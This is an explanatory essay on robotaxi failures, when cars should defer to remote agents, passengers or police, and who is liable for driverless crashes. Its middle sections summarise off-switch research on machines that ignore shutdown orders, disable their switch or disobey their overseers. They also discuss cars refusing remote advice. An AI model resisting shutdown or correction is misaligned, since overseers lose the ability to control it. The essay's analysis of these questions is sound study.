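The five cars in Phoenix and the seven in the Bay Area are examples of correlated failure, in which many cars go wrong together for a shared reason. If ten human drivers approach a badly marked road closure, and each independently has a one-in-ten chance of driving into it, one will do so on average, and the chance that all ten will is one in ten billion. Ten cars with identical software that misreads one closure in ten would also average one car per closure, but at one closure in ten, all ten cars would drive in.

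Real cars behave less alike than this, because each arrives at a different moment and its sensors record a slightly different scene. Real drivers are also less independent, since they copy the car in front. The difference still matters to a road crew, because one stray car is easier to handle than seven.

Many Waymo cars also failed at the same time in San Francisco on 4 July 2026. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) reports that more than 30 got stuck in the only parking area for the fireworks show and blocked it for hours. Mayor Lurie wrote to the state that the cars had struggled with growing traffic and crowds even before the show. By the end of the show, cars had stopped in traffic lanes and trapped public shuttle buses.

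Some of the cars had run out of charge. Waymo's cars also often travel in a line. Sam Gebler, president of the local firefighters' union, says that if the first one "doesn't know what to do", the others stop behind it and block the road. Both problems help explain how a jam spreads, but not what stopped the first cars that evening. In response to the mayor's criticism, Waymo said it had successfully served other major events, including World Cup matches.

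Drivers in those 30 cars could have reversed, waved each other through or mounted a kerb, but they could not have recharged a flat battery. A fireworks crowd can also bring human drivers to a standstill. A few employees at the scene with authority to move the cars might have helped nearly as much as a driver in every car.

Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan also stopped in large numbers in 2026. A mass stoppage alone does not show that the cars' driving judgement failed, because a fleet may share a data network and central servers as well as software. A person in each car, unlike remote staff, could drive it away even if the network had failed, as long as the manual controls still worked.

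### How a low crash rate can hide a serious fault

These failures are consistent with the low injury-crash rate of Waymo's cars. Suppose 20 of their 183 injury crashes were ones that no ordinary driver would have caused. The cars would still have had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, because the software would have avoided far more ordinary crashes than the 20 it added.

Many dangerous acts do not show up in crash rates. A car can pass a stopped school bus while the children happen to be on the pavement, or drive through an empty part of a construction site, without causing a crash. If cars do such things often enough, one will eventually hit someone.

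Even hundreds of millions of miles of driving may include very few examples of a particular emergency. Suppose that once every 10 million miles, a driverless car comes across a person lying in the road after being hit by another vehicle. In 271 million miles, the fleet would meet about 27 such cases. If it handled all 27 correctly, the true failure rate could still be as high as roughly one in ten, at the usual 95% confidence level.

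Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, before an August software release caused them to drive past school buses. Koopman argues that if the behaviour was new, the earlier miles "clearly did not predict safety around school buses".

A reader of Koopman's article objects that a car that is worse in a few rare situations may still be worth having if it prevents many more deaths and injuries overall, and adds that ordinary drivers commit moving violations every day. This is a good argument against taking the cars off the road altogether, but a weaker defence of Waymo's refusal in Austin, since keeping the cars away from school buses for a few hours a day would have preserved most of the benefit.

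### How quickly a fleet can be corrected

Waymo responded to the flooded road the same day by using its maps and weather controls to keep all 3,791 of its driverless vehicles away from fast roads that were likely to flood. No one could expect every human driver in a city to follow such an instruction. But this only restricted where the cars could go, and more than two weeks later Waymo was still developing a way for them to handle floodwater.

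Repairs take longer than restrictions and are less certain to work. Waymo finished updating its software eight weeks after the first known school-bus incident, but the violations continued. Human drivers can learn more quickly, after a single ticket. Koopman reports that only 2% of the drivers caught by Austin's school-bus cameras offended again. The comparison is unfair to Waymo in one respect, because its fleet shares one driving system and meets school buses far more often than any single driver does.

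Somebody also has to decide to make a fleet-wide correction. More than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the woman before the company met regulators on 3 October 2023, according to Quinn Emanuel's report. Cruise's staff planned to play a video and let the regulators ask questions. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly, and nobody from Cruise told them about the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permit on 24 October, and Cruise stopped its driverless cars everywhere two days later. Its other driverless cars, which had the same fault, had been carrying passengers for more than three weeks after the crash.

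## When the car and a person disagree, which should prevail?

A person should prevail over the car when their judgement is more reliable than the software's by enough to justify waiting for it. That depends on the question as well as on who is answering it, and an order to stop usually needs less trust than an order to go. Neither the car nor the person should always prevail. A person with authority over the Cruise car in October 2023 could have kept it from dragging a pedestrian, but in Austin on 12 January 2026 a Waymo car drove past a stopped school bus because a person gave it the wrong answer.

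### A rule for deferring

Let *p_h* be the chance that the person is right and *p_c* the chance that the car is right. *L* is the loss from a wrong choice and *W* is the cost of waiting for the person. A car that decides alone has an expected loss of (1 − *p_c*) × *L*. If it defers, the expected loss is (1 − *p_h*) × *L* + *W*. Deferring is therefore better when:

(*p_h* − *p_c*) × *L* > *W*

Take *L* = 100 and *W* = 5. A car meets an odd arrangement of cones, which its software reads correctly 80% of the time and a remote human agent 97% of the time. Asking the agent reduces the expected loss from errors by 17 and adds 5 for the wait, so the car should defer. The car must then predict whether a cyclist will clear its path in time. The agent is right 95% of the time and the car 98%. Deferring would add 3 to the expected loss from errors and another 5 for the wait, so the car should decide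 for itself.

A longer wait can reverse the answer. If a backlog of requests raised *W* to 20, asking about the cones would no longer be worthwhile, although pulling over might be better than either asking or not asking. When a pedestrian steps out, the delay while a person takes over may do as much harm as the wrong decision.

The rule also assumes the car can estimate its own reliability. If software that is right 80% of the time rates itself at 98%, it won't ask about the cones, and it loses a net benefit of 12 each time. The Cruise software had this kind of problem when it misclassified the collision.

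The car and the remote agent may also make the same errors. The agent sees the scene through the car's own cameras, so glare on a lens can mislead both. If they made their mistakes about the cones independently, both would be wrong in 0.6% of cases (0.20 × 0.03). If the agent erred only where the car did, both would be wrong in 3%, and their agreement would be much less reassuring than it looks. The agent's 97% accuracy may also come from ordinary scenes, but cars send agents the difficult ones.

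Finally, the rule uses a single *L* for every mistake. Passing a school bus while children are boarding is far worse than waiting behind one that has finished. If wrongly going is 100 times as bad as wrongly waiting, the car should go only when it is at least 99% sure that it may.

### What the theory of obedience proves

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when a robot built to serve a person would let that person switch it off. The robot can act at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to either allow the action or switch it off. The robot's only aim is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure what that is.

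A robotaxi deciding whether to squeeze past a parked lorry might face a 90% chance that doing so is worth 10 to the human and a 10% chance that it is worth −50. Acting at once is worth 9 − 5 = 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting for a human who always chooses correctly is worth 9 on average, because that human would allow the good cases and block the bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with such a human, waiting is never the worse choice, and that it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks its action could turn out either good or bad.

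But people make mistakes, and if the human in this example chose wrongly more than about 36% of the time, the robot would do better to act alone. A robot that is certain what the human wants has no reason to wait for anyone who might err. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that a machine with too much confidence will be hard to correct and one with too little will be ineffective. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of machine beliefs and human errors.

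The original proof also assumes that the human is the robot's only source of information. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that a machine with other sources may prefer to disable the switch, learn more and then decide. A robotaxi usually has another source, because it can keep watching the scene while it waits for an agent's reply.

The person and the car also know different things. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) prove that if one side knows everything the other knows, that side can be left to decide. When each knows something the other doesn't, the best policy may be for the machine to act alone in some cases and ask in others. In their example, an assistant has code for deleting files that works on either the older or the newer version of an operating system, but not both, and only the user knows which version is installed. Asking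 every time earns 1 point on average. The best policy, which earns 1.75, is to run the older code without asking, because its failure does little harm, and to ask before running the newer code, which could crash the computer.

A robotaxi and its remote agent are in a similar position. The car's sensors measure distances that are hard to judge on video, while the agent may understand a handwritten sign. The example suggests that the car should ask only when a mistake would be serious. However, Garber and colleagues found cases in which giving the human more information, or the machine less, makes the best policy defer to the human less often. Their proofs also assume that asking has no downside, which was not true during San Francisco's blackout.

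*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines the general question of whether a machine should follow orders. It considers a robot that receives a series of orders and infers from them what the person wants. The two share a goal, but only the person knows exactly what it is, and the person sometimes gives the wrong order. If the robot's model of the person is accurate, the best policy does as well as following every order when the person never errs, and better otherwise. All of that advantage comes from orders the robot disobeys, so requiring full obedience would eliminate it.

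The result changes when the robot's model of the person is wrong. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models left out some of the things the person cared about disobeyed too often, and some did worse than if they had followed every order. Robots whose models included irrelevant factors obeyed more than necessary but still did better than if they had followed every order. A car whose model of passengers covered only safety, comfort and travel time could not account for a passenger who asks it to drive past their own front door because an attacker is waiting there.

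Milli and colleagues propose a test for whether a robot's model is missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether each one, taken alone, fits the model. If the orders often don't fit, the robot should keep obeying. Milli and colleagues conclude that machines should eventually judge for themselves which orders to follow, but should "err on the side of obedience" for now.

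An off switch can fail for the same reason. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) describes a case where a programming error reverses a sign in 10% of machines. In half of those, or 5% of all cases, the machine ignores an order to shut down and causes a loss of 50. This lowers the average result by 2.5, and no outcome is worth more than 2, so the human loses on average whatever orders they give. If engineers hard-code the machine to obey the shutdown order, the human can gain 0.9 on average. But this protection also fails if the machine can avoid the situations in which the button works. Carey therefore prefers a shutdown command that depends on one small, verified module rather than on the machine's whole model of human wishes being correct.

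These are idealised machines. A real robotaxi can disobey without any incentive to, because its software can miss or misread an order, as Waymo's did with police hand signals. The results still help in judging orders to a car, because they depend on what the person giving the order knows and how often that person is wrong.

### Passengers

Passengers often know things that a car's sensors cannot detect, such as a pain in the chest or a smell of smoke, but they may be poor judges of a gap in traffic. If a drunk passenger says they are about to be sick, the car should pull over, because they are probably right and stopping does little harm, but it should not let them drive.

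The case for letting the car prevail is even clearer when the passenger is a small child. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. A toddler pressing the switch is evidence of almost nothing about how the car is driving. Milli and colleagues similarly say that an owner should be able to take over when the car is going too fast in snow, but a child should not be able to switch on manual driving by accident.

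A passenger under attack needs the car to move. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, reports that two vandals attacked a stationary Waymo in San Francisco late one night in May 2026, shattering its windscreen while Sherman Watson sat inside. For about ten minutes he could neither sound the horn nor get customer service to move the car. A horn button would have endangered nobody, but moving the car could have hurt an attacker standing in front of it, so that decision called for a remote agent who could see all round the vehicle and answer quickly.

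The company can also overrule its passengers. Police1's *Waymo calls cops on passengers, delivers them to Calif. police* (2026) reports on teenagers accused of drinking and shooting water-bead guns in a Waymo. The company called the San Mateo police, and the car waited in a parking lot until officers arrived. A taxi driver might have done the same, but passengers can choose where a robotaxi goes only while the company allows it.

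### Remote agents and the power to refuse advice

The robotaxi and truck companies say that their software makes the final decision on whether to follow remote advice, as Interiano says of Aurora's trucks. Zoox adds that its cars would not act on guidance based on an outdated picture if that guidance conflicted with what was on the road. Waymo describes a video in which a car waited to take a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. When the road cleared, the car backed up and followed the agent's advice to rejoin traffic. Waymo says it tests this ability to refuse advice in every software release.

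Even Tesla's remote driving depends on the software. An operator can take direct control only if the car's own system grants access.

Software that can refuse bad advice will also refuse some good advice. If agents were wrong in two of every 100 suggestions, and the software rejected 90% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones, it would refuse 1.8 wrong suggestions and 4.9 right ones. Nearly three quarters of its refusals would be mistakes. This may be worthwhile if each wrong suggestion could cause a crash, but it will leave some cars stopped unnecessarily.

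Smith worries that a car might refuse every suggestion a person makes. He calls this the "I'm sorry, Dave" question, after the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that will not open a door for an astronaut. Just after the San Francisco blackout, he speculated that Waymo's cars might have rejected every suggestion from the company's agents. Waymo has since blamed a backlog of requests, and there is no public evidence that the cars rejected every option. But the problem could arise wherever a car can only get out of a jam by breaking a rule its software treats as fixed, for example by mounting a kerb to let an ambulance through. Someone then has to come and move the car by hand, unless the company has authorised a person to relax that rule.

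### Police officers and strangers

A police officer's order deserves more weight than what the officer can see would justify, because the officer may know about a crash around the next bend and other people rely on drivers to obey when they plan for their own safety. A car may therefore be wrong to enter a lane even when it correctly detects that the lane is empty. On 6 November 2026, the California Highway Patrol was holding back traffic on Interstate 280 to clear debris. Potter describes in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* how a Waymo edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars and hesitated until officers closed the gap. Hogan points out that a car that gets past such a barrier may be driving on a road that workers believe is closed.

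Obeying anyone who waves is not safe either. Hogan asks what should happen if someone who is not an officer waves a robotaxi through a red light, or if police send it onto a highway where it is not allowed. In the first case, the car should require stronger evidence to obey a signal to go than a signal to stop, because obeying a false stop signal usually wastes a minute, while obeying a false signal to go can put the car in the path of cross traffic. In the second case, an officer's order conflicts with a regulator's rule. Software can't settle that by estimating who is more accurate, so police and regulators need to agree in advance on what the car should do.

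A stranger has no authority over a robotaxi but can still stop it by standing in front of it. Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026) reports that, according to police and company officials, a man had been trapping the cars and throwing cartons of eggs at them. No sensible rule would let the car push him aside. It could reverse if the road behind were clear, and a remote agent could tell it that the man was not about to cross. Otherwise, someone has to persuade or compel him to move.

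### Stopping, steering and going forward

A needless stop does little harm on a quiet street, so a car there can accept an order to stop from almost any passenger, officer or remote agent without checking how reliable they are. An order to go forward needs more care, but the software can still brake for an obstacle while it obeys. Remote steering is riskier still, because the remote person must keep judging the scene from delayed video. That risk is a good reason for limits like Tesla's, which allow direct control to begin only from a standstill and after a connection check.

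The power to stop a car doesn't help when it has already stopped in the wrong place. Motor1's *'The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won't Move'* reports that a woman spent 50 minutes behind two motionless Waymos at a junction and finally called the police. An officer might have cleared the junction in a minute if they could have ordered the cars forward, with the software still detecting people and vehicles.

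Stopping is dangerous on a railway crossing, in a smoke-filled tunnel, in front of a fire engine or within reach of an attacker. On a freeway, a driver approaching a stationary car at 65 miles per hour needs about 89 metres to stop, even if they react in one second. With Waymo's 2-mile-per-hour tool, a stopped car would take about 22 seconds to travel 20 metres. That is a long time to be partly in a traffic lane, but it is better than staying there.

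ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026) illustrates the difficulty. Elliot Slade was riding along Highway 101 when his Waymo entered a construction zone. It "went through the cones and then sped up", he said, and police followed. He had good reason to want the car to stop, but stopping immediately could have left it among road workers or in the path of other vehicles, depending on where it was.

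An order to stop should therefore usually mean "stop at the next safe place". But the car has to find that place with the same software that may have just gone wrong. Carey's argument supports a simple brake that works independently of the driving software, since engineers can test it thoroughly. However, such a brake cannot distinguish a side street from a railway crossing. A car could use its driving software to pull over, with the simple brake slowing it gradually if it has not begun to do so within a few seconds of the order. This would still sometimes stop a car in a bad place, but a car that has failed to respond to the order is already in danger.

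### Intruders in the network

An override that works for staff may also work for an intruder. Interiano argues that nobody outside Aurora can drive its trucks remotely, because the company built no remote control of steering, brakes or accelerator. That design protects strongly against remote driving, but not against false advice. An intruder posing as a remote agent could still tell a robotaxi that a red light was green, as a real agent once did by mistake.

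The companies encrypt these connections and require staff to prove who they are. Waymo limits each agent's account to the functions the agent is certified to use, and an outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, examined its remote assistance programme in 2025. Zoox uses a private wireless network. These measures make a break-in harder, but they do much less against a dishonest employee with a valid login. Limits on remote commands help against both intruders and dishonest employees. Because Tesla caps remote driving at 10 miles per hour, a hijacked car would have about one forty-second of the kinetic energy it has at 65.

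Stopping is usually the safest order to give a single car, but it is one of the most dangerous to give a whole fleet. If all 4,488 of Waymo's cars braked where they were, they could block ambulances in several cities at once. The company still needs some power over every car, which it has used to keep them away from roads likely to flood. A sensible precaution would be to require a second person to approve any fleet-wide command, and to have the cars leave the traffic lane before they stop.

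## Who answers for harm when the car made the decision?

A company that runs driverless cars can fairly be held responsible for the harm they do, because it chose the software, the streets and the release date. US states differ on whether it is legally responsible. Suppose a driverless robotaxi runs a red light and breaks a cyclist's leg. If a person had been driving, the cyclist would know whom to blame and whom to sue. But some philosophers argue that when a machine has learned how to act, there may be nobody to blame.

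### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. Control requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose between alternatives. The operating manual of an ordinary machine determines who has control by specifying what the machine will do. The operator accepts responsibility for that behavior by switching the machine on. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible for the flaw.

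Matthias argues that machine learning breaks this arrangement. In one example, an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office building leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, at great cost to the business. The elevator had changed its own settings since installation, so the maker could not have predicted the delay. Matthias uses the term "responsibility gap" for cases where nobody has enough control over a machine's action to assume responsibility for it.

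*Killer robots* (Sparrow, 2007) makes a similar argument about autonomous weapons, using the case of an aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Sparrow thinks that unless the programmers were careless, it would be unfair to blame them for choices they could neither predict nor control, just as it would be unfair to blame parents for what their grown children do. It would also be unfair to blame the commanding officer, who did not choose the target, and nobody can meaningfully punish the aircraft. Sparrow concludes that using such a weapon would be unethical, because someone must be able to answer for deaths in war.

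Applied to the red light, the argument has five steps:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if they could foresee and control what caused it.
2. The company could not foresee or control the decision to cross on red, because the software had learned its behaviour from examples.
3. The passenger could not foresee or control it either.
4. The software cannot bear responsibility, because nobody can meaningfully blame or punish it.
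5. So nobody is responsible for the cyclist's broken leg.

### What the company could foresee

The second step is the weakest, because engineers can foresee a kind of error without knowing when or where it will happen. Suppose tests show that the software misreads one red light in ten million, and the fleet meets 50 million red lights a year. The company should expect about five such errors a year, and the chance of a year with none is below 1%.

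Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, argues that unpredictability alone does not excuse anyone. Someone who chooses to use a device they know to be dangerous and random is responsible for the harm it does. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, accepting that a maker might be responsible for selling adaptive elevators without a proper warning.

Matthias's elevator also kept learning after its maker handed it over. Robotaxi companies keep much more control. Waymo built and installed the software release that contained the fault that sent its cars past stopped school buses, and later replaced it. Its engineers may not be able to read what a neural network has learned, but they can test the network, restrict where the cars drive and withdraw the software.

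Responsibility is harder to assign when a company tested thoroughly, disclosed the remaining error rate and had no practical way to reduce it. Sparrow says that when a maker has openly acknowledged a limitation, responsibility passes to whoever uses the system anyway. But a robotaxi company usually both develops the software and runs the service, so it has nobody to pass the responsibility to.

Nyholm also denies that the car acts alone. If an adult plans a bank robbery and supervises a child who holds the gun, the adult is responsible even though the child does most of the work. Likewise, people set the car's goals, supervise it and can stop or change it. To find out who is responsible, Nyholm would ask who supervises the car, who can stop it, whose preferred driving style it follows, who can best observe its behaviour and who understands how it works.

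For a robotaxi, the answer to each of these questions is mainly the company. For a privately owned car, the answers are divided between the owner, who picks the destination, and the maker, who determines how the car drives. Nyholm does not settle how the two should share responsibility. Companies have taken different positions. After one of its test cars hit a bus in February 2016, Google accepted "some responsibility". When a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck that May, killing the man inside the car, Tesla said that the customer was "always in control and responsible".

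### What a passenger or owner owes

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, consider whether the law could make users responsible by requiring them to watch the road and intervene. They accept such a duty if it reduces accidents and the user has a real chance to prevent the harm. Otherwise, they argue, the state would defame people by publicly blaming them for deaths they could not have prevented.

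They doubt that anyone could stay alert for an accident that happens about once every 2 million kilometres. At that rate, someone who rides an hour a day at an average of 50 kilometres per hour would have one accident about every 110 years.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin still think users should pay something, because everyone who uses a car puts others at risk. An owner whose car hits a cyclist has done the same thing as other owners and was just unlucky. They therefore propose that all users share the cost through a tax or compulsory insurance. A robotaxi company could pay this charge for its riders and recover it through fares.

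They would also limit what manufacturers have to pay, unless a company knowingly sells a car with a major safety defect. They worry that heavy liability might stop companies from developing cars that save lives. That worry was reasonable in 2014, but it is less convincing for a company with as few injury claims as Waymo. Such a company could compensate everyone its cars injured for less than it costs to insure human drivers over the same distance, unless courts awarded far more against a large company than against a driver.

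### Compensation and blame

The cyclist may want both money and someone to blame, and the law can provide the money much more easily. Danaher explains in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* that strict liability would make a company pay without proof that it was at fault, and vicarious liability would make it pay for what someone or something else did. A public insurance fund could also pay.

Punishment is harder to justify. Danaher cites psychological evidence that people who suffer harm look for a culprit who deserves to suffer in return. But someone deserves this only if they intended the harm, were reckless or were grossly negligent, and an engineer who did careful work meets none of these conditions. Danaher uses the term "retribution gap" for the mismatch that arises when people want to punish someone but no one deserves it.

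The philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap, as Danaher (2022) reports in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*. In his view, if nobody is a fitting target for blame, the demand for blame is mistaken. This is convincing when everyone involved took proper care. Human drivers can also cause harm without being to blame, since a careful one may still kill a child who runs out from behind a parked car. But outsiders may also fail to find a culprit because the company has hidden who knew about a fault and who approved the release.

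In the same paper, Danaher argues that we should welcome some responsibility gaps. A doctor who must choose which of two patients gets the only ventilator will feel guilty either way, and letting a machine choose could spare the doctor that guilt. This argument does not apply to the red light case, because the software made an error and stopping would have wronged nobody.

### The red-light crash in court

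If a person had driven through the red light, the cyclist could sue for negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. When no person was driving, US claims tend to become product liability claims, in which a maker pays for harm its defective product caused.

| | Negligence by a human driver | Product liability for a driverless car |
|---|---|---|
| What the cyclist must prove | The driver failed to take reasonable care and so caused the injury | The car or its software was defective and so caused the injury |
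| Main evidence | Witnesses, video, the timing of the lights | The car's logs, its software, test results |
| Who explains the evidence | Often nobody needs to | Software and safety experts |
| Standard of comparison | What a reasonable driver would have done | Often, whether a safer design was feasible |
| Who pays | The driver, an insurer or the driver's employer | The maker or its insurer |

A good record also counts differently in the two kinds of claim. A driver who has had no crashes in thirty years still has to pay for running one red light. A company might argue that software that misreads one light in ten million is not defective, because no feasible design does better. The cyclist would then have to dispute the design of the whole system, even though everyone agrees that the light was red.

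The cost of suing can keep a claim from reaching court. Suppose, with invented figures, that the cyclist has lost $60,000. A negligence claim with a 90% chance of success and $10,000 in costs is worth $44,000 on average. A product claim with a 60% chance of success and $150,000 in expert costs would lose the cyclist $114,000 on average. With those odds and costs, a product claim is worthwhile only for losses above $250,000, so people with moderate injuries would depend on what the company or its insurer chose to offer.

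Product liability can help victims because they do not always have to show that anyone was careless, and courts can sometimes infer a defect when a product fails in a way that a sound one would not. Running a clearly visible red light might be such a failure. The cyclist could also claim that the company itself was negligent, for example in deciding to deploy the car. Koopman, in *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, goes too far in saying that companies are immune to negligence claims for harm their technology causes. It is harder for the cyclist to get a court to treat the software's driving as careless in the way a person's would be.

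### A duty of care for the computer driver

Koopman proposes giving computer drivers the same duty of care as human drivers. If a person would have been negligent to enter the junction, the software would count as negligent too. Since software has no money and cannot appear in court, the company would be liable. The cyclist could then win with a video of the red light, without having to find the faulty part of the program.

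State laws now conflict on who the driver is. Susanna Gallun, a lawyer at the University of Texas at Austin who tracks these laws, says in an interview in Yoshida's *Robotaxi's Million Dollar Question* that Texas treats the automated driving system as the operator, which replaces claims against a driver with claims about products and companies. Alabama treats a person who remotely operates a commercial vehicle as its operator, so that person can face the same negligence claims and traffic charges as a driver in the cab. Koopman says that Oklahoma makes the computer responsible, which is useless to a victim because a computer is not a legal person.

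Responsibility for the crash is even harder to assign when a remote agent makes a mistake. Koopman imagines a shuttle on a fixed route whose operator sits on board and uses two pedals to stop and go at traffic lights. This operator is plainly a driver. Koopman then moves the operator to a remote office, replaces the pedals with "stop" and "go" buttons, and lets software handle most of the lights. Eventually the operator connects only when the software cannot tell whether a light is red or green. Finally, the company changes the operator's job title to "assistant" and says that no person was driving, although nothing technical has changed.

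An operator's role can change through a series of small steps. Someone who joins a scene for a few seconds knows less about it than a driver on board, which may excuse some mistakes. But the shuttle enters the junction because a person pressed "go", and a new job title is a poor reason to release the employer from liability. Gallun says employers are liable for their employees' negligence under ordinary employment law, but laws that name the automated driving system as the driver leave it unclear who is liable for remote agents' mistakes. Remote agents have already made such mistakes with Waymo's cars in San Francisco and Austin.

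The industry argues that remote assistants do not drive because the automated driving system performs the whole driving task, and it cites SAE International's definitions in support. Koopman replies that SAE's standard does not cover safety and was not written to settle legal duties. Koopman also accuses companies of running a long campaign to avoid accountability for reckless driving by their software. That accusation is a critic's account of their motives, but the objection to using engineering definitions to decide liability does not depend on it.

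Gallun raises a more difficult objection, that courts have no settled idea of what "reasonable automated driving" means. A red light is an easy case because the rule is the same for everyone, but it is harder to say what the car should have done about the child in Santa Monica. If the software has to do only what a reasonable person would, a company could escape liability when its car brakes as slowly as a person, even if the car could have stopped sooner. An equal duty of care would therefore work best as a minimum, with product liability still available when a company could have made its software much safer than a human driver.

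### Britain's answer

Britain has decided in advance who will answer for harm. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, every vehicle the government authorises to drive itself must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for keeping the vehicle safe and legal whenever it drives itself. The company must be of good repute, financially sound and able to do the job. If nobody in the vehicle is in charge, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey and detect and respond to problems. In the red-light crash, the authorised entity would be accountable to the government for a fault in the software, and the operator for a remote agent's wrong answer, though one company could hold both roles.

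The Act also protects the "user-in-charge", a person who is in a position to take control but is not driving while the automation is on. This person commits no offence through the way the vehicle drives, but can still break the law by being drunk or unqualified. If the vehicle demands a takeover, the protection lasts until the time allowed for it runs out. The Act requires this period to be long enough for the person to prepare and take control, but does not set a number of seconds. The vehicle must also deal safely with someone who fails to respond. If it doesn't, and this causes the offence, the person keeps the protection.

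The government must base its safety principles on the standard of "careful and competent human drivers", and the vehicles must make Britain's roads safer. The careful-driver standard is stricter than beating the average driver. Suppose careful drivers crash 40% less often than average. Software that crashes 30% less often than average would probably make the roads safer but still fall short of the standard.

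A separate law from 2018 deals with compensation. If an insured car on the government's list of self-driving vehicles causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The insurer, rather than the cyclist, would have to find the defect.

Most of the 2024 scheme is not yet in operation. The government cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved a statement of safety principles. Bourne (2026) reports in *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* that a consultation on ten draft principles opened in June 2026 and was to close on 9 September. Permits for automated passenger services became available on 15 May, but the penalties for breaking the permit rules did not take effect at the same time, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026). London's first robotaxi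 service began under ordinary private hire licences, which require a human driver, as Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*.

### Tickets and crimes

A traffic ticket normally goes to the driver. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn but had no driver to ticket. Since July 2026, California officers have been able to send the company a notice of noncompliance, which it must pass on to the Department of Motor Vehicles. Elsewhere, companies already receive citations, as Waymo did for passing school buses.

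A fine that hurts a driver means little to a company worth billions. A driver can also lose their licence for repeated offences, and the closest equivalent for a fleet is the threat of losing its permission to operate. Under the British Act, the government can suspend a vehicle's authorisation after a single traffic infraction, and that authorisation may cover every vehicle of the same type. Suspending a fleet over one bad lane change would be excessive, but the same error by twenty cars suggests a fault in all of them.

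Criminal law is harder to apply because most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind, which software does not have. The British Act concentrates on dishonesty about safety and creates no offence of dangerous driving by a company. Giving the government misleading safety information, or withholding information it has required, can bring up to five years in prison. The maximum rises to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of incident and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone. Senior managers who consent to the deception also commit the offence, and so may the person the company nominated as responsible for the information.

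In October 2023, Cruise staff did not tell regulators that one of the company's cars had dragged a pedestrian. Under these British rules, a company that did the same could be convicted of the five-year offence if a court found the information it gave misleading. The 14-year offence would not cover the original injury, which happened before the meetings with regulators, but it could apply if another car with the same fault then dragged someone else.

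Under the same rules, if a company tests carefully and reports honestly but its car still kills a cyclist at a red light, nobody goes to prison, and the Act's main consequences are regulatory. A grieving family may find this inadequate, but imprisoning an engineer who did nothing wrong would be unjust.

### Who can see the crash data

These rules work only if someone outside the company can find out what happened. For the red-light crash, an investigator would need the video, the colour the software assigned to the light and its confidence level. If the car requested help, the investigator would also need the question, the agent's answer and the time of each. Gallun points out that nobody can question an ADS on the witness stand, so these records must replace a driver's testimony.

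The company holds nearly all the records of the crash. A victim in the US may be able to obtain them by suing, but must do so before knowing whether the case is strong. Federal crash reports are less useful than they could be because the companies write the descriptions.

The British Act lets the government require companies to collect data and share it with public authorities and private businesses such as insurers. The government can also demand documents and interviews, and destroying records to keep them from it is a crime. A company may have to produce anyone who has done paid work for it, even someone with no other connection to the UK, such as a remote agent in the Philippines. The Act does not itself give the injured cyclist a right to the data, and how much insurers receive will depend on detailed regulations.

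### Impossibility or choice?

A European Commission report, which Danaher summarises, divides the responsibility gap into five. Applied to the red light, they call for different remedies.

| Gap | In the red-light crash | What could fill it |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | Nobody pays the cyclist | Strict liability, or an insurer that pays first |
| Accountability | Nobody explains what happened | A duty to keep and disclose the records |
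| Obligation | Nobody has to prevent the next crash | A named company with a duty to keep the cars safe |
| Virtue | Nobody is disposed to take responsibility | Partly rules, partly the company's habits |
| Culpability | Nobody deserves blame | Punishment for carelessness or concealment, where there was any |

The responsibility gap is mostly a legal choice. Legislators can close the gaps in compensation, accountability and obligation by passing laws, and Britain has begun to do so. They can encourage people in a company to take responsibility but cannot guarantee it. Only the gap in culpability can be impossible to close, because sometimes a person is hurt even though everyone took proper care. Human drivers cause harm of this kind too.

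The law review article *Regulating Robotaxis* notes that US regulators already require developers of automated cars to report more incidents and carry more insurance than ordinary drivers. It argues that regulators can do this partly because a few companies own the fleets, and that new duties will be harder to impose once automated cars are widespread and popular.

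## Does a human overseer make anyone more accountable?

A human overseer gives the victim of a crash someone to blame, but often that person could have done little to make the car safer. A driver or safety monitor can still explain in court what they saw, and the threat of losing a licence or going to prison gives them a reason to pay attention. The victim also has less need to search a company's software for a fault. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, prosecutors won a conviction against the monitor but never charged the company.

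### The crash in Tempe

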